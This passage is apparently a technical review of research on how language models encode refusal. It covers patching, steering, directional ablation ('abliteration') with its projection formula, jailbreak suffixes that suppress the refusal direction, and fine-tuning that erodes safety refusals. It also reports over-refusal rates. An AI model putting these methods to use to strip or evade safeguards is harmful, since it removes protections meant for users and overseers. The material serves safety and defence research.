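Nguyen and colleagues computed a refusal direction at every layer of every model, using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Activations are larger in later layers, so a longer difference vector there doesn't necessarily mean a stronger signal. To correct for this, they divided each direction by the average length of the activations at its layer. For example, a difference of length 5 where activations average 50 and a difference of length 20 where they average 200 both have a magnitude of 0.1.

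In all three models, training changed the refusal direction, and each method changed it differently. The SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than to the reasoning-augmented one. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between SFT and ORPO was about 0.8 in the middle layers and fell only to 0.72 in the late layers. The choice of prompts does not seem to explain the differences. When the researchers resampled the prompts, each direction's similarity to its original was above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models, where it was 0.7 to 0.8.

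The magnitudes followed a similar pattern in Llama and Qwen. Under SFT and ORPO, the signal peaked at layers 22 to 27 of Llama's 32 and layers 22 to 30 of Qwen's 36, then declined. Under reasoning-augmented SFT, it rose gradually through the network without a sharp peak. In Gemma, however, ORPO's signal kept growing into the late layers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this may be because Gemma learned from a larger model during pretraining, but they did not test this explanation.

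The researchers conclude that the training method shapes refusal, "not just data", but their results are at least as strong evidence for the effect of the data. SFT and reasoning-augmented SFT minimize the same loss and differ only in the text of the target answers, yet their refusal directions are further apart than those of SFT and ORPO, which minimize different losses.

The similarity between SFT and ORPO is also unsurprising, because ORPO mostly trains the model to imitate the preferred answers. Nguyen and colleagues gave its preference term a weight of 0.1, so the penalty of 0.22 in the earlier worked example would add about 0.02 to the loss. Hong and colleagues designed the term to be mild, choosing a ratio of odds because a ratio of probabilities would suppress the rejected answers too strongly while the model was still learning to imitate the preferred ones. ORPO's refusal direction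 is therefore weak evidence of what a stronger preference loss would do.

Timing may explain part of the difference between the two forms of SFT. Researchers usually measure the refusal direction just before the answer begins, when an ordinary SFT model is about to either refuse or comply. The reasoning-augmented Gemma and Qwen models start with a block of reasoning whether they go on to refuse or comply, so by the first-token argument, the signal at that point should be weaker and oriented differently. This explanation works less well for Llama, whose reasoning-augmented version often refused direct harmful requests immediately, without visible reasoning.

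### How activation and attribution patching work

To find the components that produce refusal, Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching, copying activations from harmless prompts into runs on harmful ones. They measured the result with $L$, the score of the most probable refusal token minus the score of the most probable compliance token. The effect of a patch is

$$\Delta = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}$$

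Suppose $L$ is 4 on the harmful prompt and −2 on the harmless one. If a patch lowers $L$ from 4 to 1, $\Delta$ is 0.5, meaning the patch has moved the model halfway from refusing to complying. If the patch raises $L$ to 5, $\Delta$ is about −0.17, meaning the component had been suppressing refusal.

Heimersheim and Nanda write in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that breaking a behaviour by copying in activations shows which activations are necessary for it, while copying in the opposite direction shows which are sufficient to produce it. If either of two attention heads can trigger a refusal alone, replacing one leaves the other working, so both look unimportant when tested separately. Other components may also compensate for a disrupted one. In a study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, this compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect.

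Patching every component separately is slow, since Llama-3.1-8B alone has 1,024 attention heads. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the slope of $L$:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \big(h_{\text{harmless}} - h_{\text{harmful}}\big) \cdot \nabla_{h} L$$

Here $h$ is a component's activation, and the gradient is taken on the harmful prompt. The estimate is exact only if $L$ is linear in $h$. Suppose a patch moves an activation from 2 to 0, but $L$ flattens out near 2, where its slope is only 0.1. The estimated change in $L$ is 0.2, even if the true change is 1.

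Errors of this kind are common. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the estimates with exact patching. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error in Llama-3.1-8B was between 20% and 53% of the range of true effects, depending on the task. In Gemma-2-9B, it was 61% on the one task tested. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects. *AtP* (2024) describes how a component's direct and indirect effects can cancel in the gradient, so an important component appears to do nothing. None of these tests involved refusal.

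Nguyen and colleagues limited the effect of attribution patching's errors by using it only to choose which attention heads to test. They first patched the whole residual stream at each layer and kept the five layers with the largest effects. They then used attribution patching to pick five attention heads within those layers, and patched those heads and the layers' MLP blocks exactly. Their reported effects are therefore not estimates, but they could have missed important heads when choosing which to test.

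The choice of layers also limited what the researchers could find. The whole-stream effects peaked late in every model, which is almost inevitable because a patch near the end of the network replaces almost everything that determines the next token. The researchers then searched only the five layers with the strongest effects, so they mostly examined components that turn a decision into words and would have missed any that recognise harm earlier in the network.

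### The refusal circuits

The table lists the component with the largest effect in each model. Components with a positive effect promote refusal, and those with a negative effect suppress it. The last column shows how stable the ranking of components was when the researchers resampled the prompt pairs, where 1 means the order never changed.

| Model | Training | Strongest component | Effect | Ranking stability |
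|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | SFT | Attention head 25, layer 30 | −0.33 | 0.75 |
| | Reasoning-augmented SFT | MLP, layer 31 | +0.90 | 0.81 |
| | ORPO | MLP, layer 29 | Diffuse across MLPs | 0.63 |
| Gemma | SFT | MLP, layer 40 | +0.24 to +0.47 for all components | 0.45 |
| | Reasoning-augmented SFT | MLP, layer 39 | −0.44 | 0.93 |
| | ORPO | MLP, layer 38 | +0.24 to +0.47 for all components | 0.39 |
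| Qwen | SFT | MLP, layer 32 | Promotes refusal | 0.79 |
| | Reasoning-augmented SFT | MLP, layer 31 | −0.36 | 0.90 |
| | ORPO | MLP, layer 32 | +0.48 | 0.87 |

In Llama, one attention head dominates under SFT, a single MLP block dominates under reasoning-augmented SFT, and the effect is spread over several MLP blocks under ORPO. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a shift from attention heads to MLPs. The same head suppresses refusal under all three methods, but its effect weakens from −0.33 under SFT to −0.20 under reasoning-augmented SFT and −0.15 under ORPO. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this weakening may be why attack success falls in the same order.

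The dominant head works against refusal, so disabling it should make the model refuse more. This result therefore does not show that SFT leaves refusal dependent on one fragile component. By this measure, Llama's refusal is most concentrated in the reasoning-augmented model, where replacing the output of the last MLP block takes the model 90% of the way to compliance. But that model's refusal signal rises gradually over many layers, so its refusal is distributed when judged by the signal at each layer, even though it is localized when judged by the components responsible.

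The reasoning-augmented models are all labeled "MLP-dominant", but the strongest MLP block promotes refusal in Llama and suppresses it in Gemma and Qwen. The researchers had to remove the reasoning block to identify refusals only in Gemma and Qwen. If the patching measured the first word of an answer given without reasoning, it tested these two models in a state they seldom reach in normal use, which could explain why the effect is reversed.

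MLP blocks also had an advantage because the researchers patched them whole, whereas each attention head is only a small part of its layer's attention (one thirty-second in Llama). In addition, only shortlisted heads received an exact test. Qwen's MLP blocks dominated under all three training methods, so the base model seems to matter more than the training method for that model.

Gemma's results under SFT and ORPO are the hardest to interpret. Every component tested had a similar positive effect, which Nguyen and colleagues call redundant encoding. But if the components were backups for one another, replacing just one should have had little effect. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that a patch can also produce such a result by damaging the model. The damage pushes all the model's predictions closer together, which shrinks the gap between the refusal and compliance tokens. In the earlier example,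 a patch that brought $L$ from 4 to 0 would score 0.67 without revealing anything specific about refusal. General damage could therefore account for some of Gemma's uniform effects.

The instability of Gemma's rankings under SFT and ORPO is less worrying than it looks because components with nearly equal effects easily change places. The strongest components' effects remained clearly different from zero. However, 18 of the 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance between two matched runs of the same Gemma ORPO model, so some of the noise comes from the measurements themselves.

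Resampling the prompts also doesn't test whether the same components would matter for differently worded requests. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that circuits can change even when researchers only resample the original prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the choice of metric and of replacement input could also change the result. Nguyen and colleagues used one set of prompts and one metric throughout.

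### Steering the models towards refusal

The researchers next tried to change behaviour by adding a multiple of the refusal direction to the activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha r$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards refusing. The researchers applied this intervention to the whole residual stream at several layers, and separately to the output of single attention heads. In the whole-stream tests on Gemma and Qwen, they compared five "recognition layers", where the refusal signal was strongest, with five "execution layers", where patching had the largest effects.

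Steering worked best in the recognition layers of the reasoning-augmented Gemma model. Attack success on 250 WildJailbreak prompts fell from 36.0% to 17.2%, while accuracy on 200 general knowledge questions hardly changed. Steering the execution layers reduced attack success by only about 5 points. In the SFT version of Qwen, steering the recognition layers cut attack success from 32.8% to 5.6%, but accuracy fell from 59% to 30%. Steering had little effect on the reasoning-augmented Qwen model, where attack success went from 32.4% to 30.8%. Reasoning-augmented training produced the most steerable Gemma model but the least steerable Qwen model.

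In Llama, steering destroyed general ability under every method. At $\alpha = 10$, accuracy fell from 35.5% to zero after SFT, from 31.5% to 4% after reasoning-augmented SFT, and from 28.5% to zero after ORPO. Nguyen and colleagues take this to mean that safety and general ability overlap inside Llama. But the questions had four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the ORPO model was barely above that before steering. Nguyen and colleagues also did not adjust the size of the push to each model's activations, so the same push would disturb a model with small activations more than one with large ones.

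Steering should change nothing when $\alpha$ is zero, so the recognition and execution tests should start from identical scores. But for Qwen's ORPO version, the starting accuracy was 49.5% in one test and 57.0% in the other. The researchers acknowledge that their intervention code affects the baseline, and they ran each test once. A drop of 19 or 27 points in attack success is probably real, but differences of a few points mean little.

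Steering single heads had almost no effect in Gemma and made Llama produce repetitive text. In one example, Llama repeated the question even when the steering strength was zero, which suggests that the repetition came from a fault in the intervention rather than from how Llama stores refusal.

### The proposed three-way trade-off

Nguyen and colleagues propose that safe alignment should meet three conditions. Refusal should not be concentrated in a few components, strengthening it should not harm general ability, and developers should be able to correct it with small, local edits. They call this a trilemma because none of their methods met all three.

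None of these nine models met all the conditions, but the experiments do not show that the conditions conflict. Gemma's ORPO version comes close to meeting them. Its refusal appeared spread over many components, and steering left its general ability intact. Steering it away from refusing reduced over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4%, while attack success rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. It failed mainly on correction through a single head. The researchers tested this in only three of the nine models, none of them reasoning-augmented, so the results cannot show which method makes refusal easiest to correct.

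Part of the trade-off between wide distribution and local correction also follows from the definitions. If a disposition such as refusal depends a little on many components, editing one of them will not change it much, whichever training method produced it. Whether easy local correction is desirable depends on who has access to the weights, because an edit that lets a developer adjust refusal may let someone else remove it.

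Nguyen and colleagues did not measure how easily refusal can be removed, either by ablating the refusal direction or by training the models further on other data. That direction is only one of several that may be involved in refusal (see "Removing a direction from the activations"). They also tested only one size of each model. Testing reasoning-augmented SFT is not a substitute for testing self-critique training, because GPT-4o supplied the reasoning and the models never revised their own answers against written principles.

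### Whether ORPO can stand for preference training

ORPO was the only preference method in the comparison, and other studies suggest that it can behave quite differently from DPO. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained an already safe version of Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems with several losses. Jailbreaks succeeded 6.8% of the time after ORPO, 8.5% after SFT and 9.1% after DPO, averaged over different amounts of training. The methods were too close to separate on three other kinds of data, and the study measured only behaviour.

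*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference when it compared four methods in models that take both images and text. The models were trained to decline questions that an image does not contain enough information to answer. SimPO is a preference method that, like ORPO, needs no reference model. The table gives the percentage of 900 such questions that each model declined without extra instructions.

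| Model | Before training | SFT | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9 | 87.7 | 83.9 | 40.4 | 20.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6 | 90.3 | 87.3 | 31.1 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 | 94.9 | 94.2 | 88.7 | 38.9 |

ORPO's results were within four points of SFT's in every model, which fits the view that most of ORPO's effect comes from its imitation term. DPO's effect depended heavily on the model. Even high refusal rates could include answers that combined refusal language with an attempt to answer, which made up to a third of the answers after ORPO and nearly as many after SFT.

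Suresh and colleagues also found a direction in the activations that controls this kind of refusal. Adding it raised refusal by 1 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model and the instructions, and random directions did not have the same effect. But they computed the direction from the original models and applied it only to those. They did not examine the activations of the SFT, DPO, ORPO or SimPO versions, so we don't know whether the SFT and ORPO versions, which behaved so similarly, also store this refusal in the same way.

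## Removing a direction from the activations

Researchers usually test how easily someone could remove refusal by using directional ablation, which erases the refusal direction from a model's activations. Two studies have run this test on models at different stages of post-training, and in both, the model with only supervised training kept more of its refusal than models also trained on preferences. The wording of the refusals may matter as much as the training stage, and a model that keeps refusing after one direction is removed may still fail a slightly different test.

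### The projection and what it can miss

Let $x$ be an activation and $\hat{r}$ the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Ablation replaces $x$ with

$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

The dot product measures how far $x$ extends along the direction, and the subtraction removes that component, leaving everything perpendicular to the direction unchanged. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and token position so that no later layer could put the direction back.

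Suppose activations have three entries, and a model refuses whenever the second entry is above 1. Harmless prompts give (1, 0, 0) and harmful prompts give (1, 4, 0). The difference in means is (0, 4, 0), so $\hat{r}$ is (0, 1, 0). For a harmful prompt, the dot product of the activation and $\hat{r}$ is 4. Ablation leaves (1, 0, 0), the same activation as for a harmless prompt, so the model no longer refuses anything.

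A second model also uses the third entry. Requests about fraud give (1, 4, 3), requests about weapons give (1, 4, −3), and the model refuses if the second entry is above 1 or the third is more than 2 away from zero. With equal numbers of both kinds of request, the 3 and −3 cancel in the average, so the refusal direction is again (0, 1, 0). Ablating it leaves (1, 0, 3) and (1, 0, −3), and the model still refuses both kinds of request. The differences between its harmful and harmless activations have a stable rank of 25/16, or about 1.6, compared with 1 for the first model. A modest second component can therefore be enough to preserve refusal, although someone who found the third axis could still remove it by erasing both directions.

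### One direction in 13 chat models

Arditi and colleagues found that the refusal direction was largely both necessary and sufficient for refusal in the 13 chat models described earlier. They tested necessity by ablating the direction on 100 harmful instructions, and sufficiency by adding it on 100 harmless ones. With the direction added, for example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

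Removing the direction did little other damage. In the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by at most 1.4 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell in all five families, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The researchers point out that this test includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

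The direction also seems to matter when nobody is editing the activations. Arditi and colleagues studied a jailbreak of Qwen 1.8B that adds a meaningless string of text to a request. The string reduced the activation along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless prompt, while random strings of the same length did not. This was one string in one small model, but it suggests that refusal normally depends on the direction. The researchers also note that the direction could represent harm or danger instead of refusal itself.

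Six of the 13 models had learned to refuse through fine-tuning alone, and seven through preference optimization. For two of the families, the paper gives exact figures for a separate set of 159 harmful requests, and the table shows the percentage that received a harmful answer. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation.

| Model | Alignment type | Before ablation | After, with system prompt | After, without system prompt |
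|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | Fine-tuning | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | Fine-tuning | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | Fine-tuning | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama-2 7B | Preference optimization | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | Preference optimization | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | Preference optimization | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |

The preference-trained Llama-2 models look much more robust than the Qwen models with the system prompt, but most of the difference disappears without it. Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, although further analysis by Arditi and colleagues suggests that the prompt's content doesn't fully explain the difference. The last column better reflects what the weights store, because the system prompt is part of the input and anyone with the weights can leave it out. By that measure, ablation disabled most refusal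 in both families. The two larger Llama-2 models held up somewhat better than Qwen, but the families differ in too many ways to attribute this to preference training.

### SFT models and preference-trained models

Du and colleagues ablated refusal directions in the three versions of Llama-3.1-8B that they had probed for truth. Only Meta's Instruct version had been through preference training. They took a direction from each model and tested it on that model and any later ones. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful prompts that each model refused.

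| Model | No ablation | Own direction removed | SFT model's direction removed | Base model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 21 | 17 | – | – |
| SFT | 99 | 79 | – | 99 |
| Instruct | 98 | 1 | 36 | 95 |

Ablating each model's own refusal direction removed almost all refusals from the Instruct model but only about a fifth from the SFT model. A poor estimate of the SFT model's direction probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because adding that direction made the SFT model refuse every harmless prompt, and removing it from the Instruct model eliminated nearly two-thirds of that model's refusals. The direction was therefore sufficient but not necessary for refusal in the SFT model.

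Removing the base model's direction hardly affected the Instruct model. Similarly, the Gemma-2-9B chat model still refused 87% of harmful prompts without the base direction, but none without its own. In Qwen-1.5-0.5B, however, removing the base direction cut refusal from 85% to 13%, nearly as much as removing the chat model's own direction, which cut it to 4%. Du and colleagues count this as limited transfer, but it fits the earlier finding that chat training in this Qwen model reinforces a mechanism that pretraining had already produced.

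Labunets's comparison of OLMo-2 1B versions, described at the outset, showed a gap in the same direction. Ablation reduced refusal less in the SFT version than in the DPO version and the two later ones. This comparison has the advantage that each version was trained from the one before.

The refusal direction hardly changed between versions, so it is puzzling that refusal was more robust in the SFT version. The first-token account in "What the training losses predict" links fragile refusal to a low stable rank, but it cannot explain this difference because the versions' refusal activations had similar stable ranks.

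A change in how readily the model refuses could explain this result. Suppose the main direction contributes 5 units towards refusing a harmful request, other parts of the activations contribute 2, and the SFT model refuses when the total is above 1. Ablating the main direction leaves 2 units, so the model still refuses. If later training raises the threshold to 3, the full 7 units still make the model refuse as reliably as before, but the 2 units left after ablation are no longer enough. The refusal direction and the stable rank are the same in both cases.

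Du and colleagues added the base model's refusal direction to harmless prompts. The SFT model then refused 85% of them, the base model 59% and the Instruct model 8%. The researchers infer that the SFT model may be more inclined to refuse in general, and that DPO may have reduced this inclination in the Instruct model. Preference data often reward helpful answers, so DPO could plausibly raise the threshold for refusing. Alternatively, DPO could have strengthened the main direction and left refusal more dependent on it. That would normally lower the stable rank, but Labunets did not observe a drop. Neither study measured a threshold, so the first explanation remains a hypothesis.

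The two results agree, but they don't show that preference training makes refusal fragile. The models in both comparisons also differ in their training data, and the OLMo versions differ in how much training they received. Meta's Instruct model did not go through Tulu's SFT stage, so the Llama comparison cannot isolate what a preference stage adds.

More training alone does not obviously explain this pattern. In the chemistry experiment described earlier, refusal became harder to remove as training went on, whereas in the released OLMo versions it was easier to remove from the later ones. But that experiment was small and used only supervised training, so it may be weak evidence about a full post-training run.

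Qwen's chat models were aligned by fine-tuning alone, and ablation disabled most of their refusal. Supervised training can therefore leave refusal about as vulnerable to ablation as preference training does. To isolate the effect of the loss function, researchers could start with two copies of one SFT model, then train one to imitate the preferred answers and the other by DPO on the same pairs. After matching their refusal rates, they could ablate both copies.

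### Training on explained refusals

Changing the text of the refusals used in training can make a large difference, even with the same loss function. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) used supervised training to teach three chat models a longer form of refusal. ("Abliteration" is a popular name for directional ablation done by editing the weights.) Each answer contained a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason, in that order. GPT-4o wrote these answers for 4,289 harmful prompts, and the researchers mixed in 5,711 ordinary instructions to keep the models useful.

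They then ablated one direction from each of the original and retrained models, choosing the direction that reduced refusals the most while keeping at least 70% of the model's answers coherent. The table shows the percentage of 550 harmful questions that each model refused, the percentage of its answers that were coherent after ablation, and its MMLU score before and after.

| Model | Refused before | Refused after | Coherent after | MMLU before and after |
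|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100.0 | 20.7 | 100.0 | 47.5, 46.8 |
| With explained refusals | 100.0 | 92.7 | 89.1 | 46.4, 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100.0 | 65.6, 64.0 |
| With explained refusals | 100.0 | 90.9 | 98.7 | 65.0, 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100.0 | 60.9, 59.6 |
| With explained refusals | 100.0 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 59.6, 54.4 |

After ablation, the retrained models kept more than 90% of their refusals, while the originals kept 14% to 21%. Retraining lowered MMLU scores by about one point. Ablation harmed the retrained models' abilities more than the originals', especially in Llama and the smaller Qwen model. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal has become entangled with the models' general functioning. Among the other directions they tried, those that removed more refusal also tended to do more damage.

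Their explanation is that short, uniform refusals concentrate the safety signal in one direction, while longer ones spread it over many. As evidence, they report that ablation shrank the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts less in the retrained models. This evidence is weaker than it appears. In Llama, the distance fell by 26% in the original model and 18% in the retrained one, a small difference compared with the gap in refusal rates. After ablation, the distance was also smaller in the retrained Llama than in the original (61 against 83), yet the retrained model refused more than four times as often.

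Several features of the new answers could be responsible. They open with words about the topic, so their first tokens probably vary far more than those of stock refusals. If the first-token account is right, this alone would help. The refusal also comes later, after the overview, so a direction measured just before the answer begins may represent the decision to refuse less well. The explanation at the end may or may not contribute.

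The experiment also lacked a control model retrained on the same prompts with short refusals, which would have shown whether explanations add anything to the effect of further refusal training. The researchers instead compared the retrained models with the originals, which had received no extra safety training, so part of the benefit could come simply from 4,289 more examples of refusing. The retrained models had also most recently gone through supervised training, as had the SFT models that resisted ablation in the other two studies.

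The model was trained with the ordinary SFT loss and was more robust than the Tulu SFT model, although the tests were not the same. If the text of the refusals explains most of the difference, two developers who both use SFT could end up with very different refusal mechanisms.

Explained refusals are one of several defences against ablation. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) reports that most existing defences are applied during training, and proposes one that can be applied afterwards. Some models trained with probes also resist ablation (see "Whether the disposition survives further training").

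### The case for several directions

If refusal normally depends on several directions, testing one at a time will understate how much a determined attacker could remove. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found multiple directions controlling refusal, arranged in what they call concept cones. A cone contains every direction made by adding positive amounts of a few basic directions. A three-dimensional refusal cone has three basic directions, and any such sum of them also produces refusal.

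According to that work, perpendicular directions also cannot be assumed to be independent. Ablating one can change how strongly later layers activate another, because the layers in between are not linear. Researchers therefore have to intervene on each direction and measure the effect on the others to determine how many separate mechanisms there are, rather than rely on geometry alone.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports such a test for the 11 kinds of refusal it distinguishes. The directions for refusing to help with crime and with hate speech were almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.92, while those for over-refusal and for incomplete requests were almost perpendicular, at −0.06. Gemma-2-9B refused every request in all 11 categories before the researchers ablated one direction derived from safety prompts. Afterwards, it still refused 0% to 15% of requests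 in the seven categories related to harm, policy and over-refusal, and 34% to 45% in the other four, which cover missing information, missing abilities and questions that treat the model as a person.

Removing the safety direction thus eliminated more than half of the refusals unrelated to safety, but a good part of them remained. This is consistent with refusal having a shared component and others specific to the reason for refusing. The paper's sparse autoencoder analysis supports this, since a core set of features appears in all the kinds of refusal, alongside others tied to a topic or style. *Decoy Direction Optimization* relies on a similar separation. It removes an over-refusal direction from the weights to restore answers to harmless requests, while keeping the model's resistance to ablation. If all refusal lay along a single direction, this would also weaken the refusal of harmful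 requests.

The case for several directions is weaker if we consider only harmful requests. In Gemma, one direction was enough to disable nearly all safety-related refusals, which agrees with Arditi and colleagues. Much of the evidence for additional directions comes from a broader definition of refusal, which includes responses to requests that a model cannot fulfil or interpret.

The choice of prompts used to estimate the direction matters a great deal. Across a pool of all 11 kinds of request, directions derived from a single kind removed between 0% and 14% of Gemma's refusals, while a direction derived from all of them together removed 81%. In Qwen-7B, directions of this mixed type removed anywhere from 17% to 64%, depending only on which prompts the researchers happened to draw, with an average of 35%. (The paper's summary table gives 87% for this model, but its detailed results list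 that figure under a different set of prompts.)

A failed ablation is therefore hard to interpret. The model may spread refusal over several directions, or the researchers may have estimated the one important direction badly. The model may have a low threshold for refusing, as in the example above. It may also have backup features. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites work that found refusal features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed. A successful ablation is more informative, since it shows that the model's refusals depend on that direction. Robustness claims would be more convincing if researchers drew several sets of prompts, reported the worst result, and then tried removing more than one direction at a time.

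Having to remove several directions could still hinder an attacker somewhat in practice, because removing them all may damage the model's other abilities. Labunets notes that the attacker would also need directions that carry over to new prompts.

### Keyword scores and deflection

The measured amount of refusal that remains also depends on how researchers detect refusals. The simplest method is to search for stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". Arditi and colleagues used this method but added a separate classifier for harmful content, because an answer without these phrases may give useful, dangerous instructions, or it may be incoherent or off topic.

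Khindkar and Povarova show how much the two measures can differ. They studied two directions in Gemma-2-9B that were about 75 degrees apart, one for harmful requests and one for questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt contains. They used a sparse autoencoder to switch off the features most closely linked to each direction, then had both a phrase-based classifier and another language model score the answers.

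Switching off the features for self-reference cut refusals of such questions from 100% to 35%, according to the phrase-based classifier. The judge's labels changed much less. It labelled 65% of the original answers as refusals and 35% as deflections, which avoid the question without formally declining. Afterwards, it labelled 40% as refusals, 50% as deflections and 10% as neither. The average score on a compliance scale from 0 to 5 rose by only 0.2, with a confidence interval that included zero. The model mostly stopped using the language of refusal but still withheld the information.

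For harmful requests, switching off the matching features lowered the refusal rate from 100% to 55% but raised average compliance by only 0.85 points out of five, though that increase was statistically clear. These tests used only 10 to 20 prompts of each kind and suppressed a set of features instead of projecting out one direction, so the exact gap may not carry over to ordinary ablation.

However, there is reason to expect the same problem there. When Khindkar and Povarova added the direction for harmful requests to questions about the model itself, Gemma still refused most of them, but its use of words about danger and harm rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size had no such effect. The direction evidently influences how the model words a refusal as well as whether it refuses. In another test, which suppressed features in a late layer, Gemma replaced some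 first-person refusals with warnings such as "This is a dangerous request", which a search for "I cannot" would miss.

Such errors can affect a comparison of training methods if the methods teach different wording. Du and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase from their list, which includes general openings such as "I am not" and "I don't". Some of the 79% that survived in the SFT model could be answers that merely began this way, and some of the refusals missing from the Instruct model could be deflections worded differently. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 79% and 1%, but the true gap could be considerably smaller. Labunets used a classifier trained to recognise refusals, so the difference between the OLMo versions does not depend on a list of phrases. Abu Shairah and colleagues used a judge that sorted answers into safe and unsafe, so it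 could have counted a neutral overview with no refusal after it as a refusal. A second classifier gave similar results, between 89% and 95%, but it also classified answers by safety.

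## Whether the disposition survives further training

Directional ablation is a deliberate attempt to remove refusal. Developers often train a finished model further on their own data, such as customer questions or computer code, and this can remove refusal by accident. Researchers test for this by training a model further in the same way and measuring how much refusal is left. In one study of both SFT and DPO, neither method protected refusal well. The wording of the refusals and the kind of further training seem to matter more than the choice between SFT and DPO. Surviving further training is also quite different from surviving ablation, since some models do well on one test and fail the other.

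### Measuring what survives

The simplest measure is what Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, call refusal erosion, the refusal rate before the further training minus the rate after it:

$$E = R_{\text{before}} - R_{\text{after}}$$

They compare erosion and not just final rates, because a model can finish with more refusal only because it started with more.

Comparing erosion between two models can also mislead when their starting rates differ. Suppose one model's refusal rate falls from 90% to 60% and another's from 30% to 15%. The first model lost twice as many percentage points, but the second lost a larger share of its starting rate, half rather than a third. Starting rates near 100% can hide large differences in how firmly two models refuse.

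Further training can also damage a model's general abilities. A model that can no longer write coherent text will neither refuse properly nor give useful instructions for causing harm. In a fair comparison of two safety-training methods, the models would start with the same refusal rate and lose the same amount of general ability during further training. Studies so far have only partly met these conditions.

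### Harmless data after SFT and after DPO

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two chat models extra safety training by SFT, with either 256 or about 10,000 examples. They also trained a version of the Llama model with DPO on safety preferences. At first, none of these versions gave harmful answers to a standard set of harmful requests. The researchers then trained all the weights on ordinary instructions and answers. The table shows the percentage of requests that drew a harmful answer, along with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

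| Model | Extra safety training | Harmful before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | MMLU before, after 100, after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6, 55.0, 28.0 |
| | SFT, 256 examples | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 66.5, 52.5, 30.6 |
| | SFT, 10,000 examples | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 63.1, 47.2, 27.6 |
| | DPO | 0 | 67.0 | 67.9 | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3, 69.7, 50.6 |
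| | SFT, 256 examples | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 74.0, 70.9, 49.3 |
| | SFT, 10,000 examples | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 73.7, 68.7, 48.5 |

After further training on 100 harmless examples, the DPO model gave harmful answers to 67% of requests, a rate between those of the two SFT versions of Llama. Guo and colleagues conclude that the fragility is not specific to any one alignment algorithm. The result is consistent with that, but it comes from a single DPO model. The SFT and DPO stages also used different learning rates, and both started from a chat model that Meta had already given supervised and preference training, so none of these models had learned to refuse from one method alone.

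The Llama results also don't separate the loss of refusal from broader damage. The Llama models' MMLU scores fell by 14 to 16 points after only 100 examples, and after 5,000 they were close to the 25% expected from guessing. The Qwen models are more informative. After 100 examples, they had lost only 3 to 5 points but gave harmful answers to about two-thirds of the requests, so at least in Qwen, refusal declined well before general knowledge did.

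Guo and colleagues also argue that refusal is more fragile than other things a model learns in post-training. They trained Llama on science questions and then on the same 100 harmless examples. The second round of training reduced its accuracy on science questions only from 90.9% to 77.4%. But Llama had scored 92.6% before any of this training, so most of the skill probably came from pretraining. A fairer comparison would use a habit the model acquired only in post-training, such as a fixed answer format.

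The Llama models trained with SFT gave far fewer harmful answers when the further training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. After LoRA training on the 100 harmless examples, they gave harmful answers to 11% and 24.5% of requests, compared with 59.6% and 85.7% when all the weights could change. Their MMLU scores did not fall with LoRA. When the LoRA training used 5,000 examples, the rates of harmful answers rose to 31% and 59%.

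Although the original Llama chat model started out slightly less safe than the two versions with extra safety training, it did better than both under LoRA, at only 2.4% after 100 examples. This did not happen in Qwen, but the Llama result illustrates how poorly a perfect initial score predicts durability.

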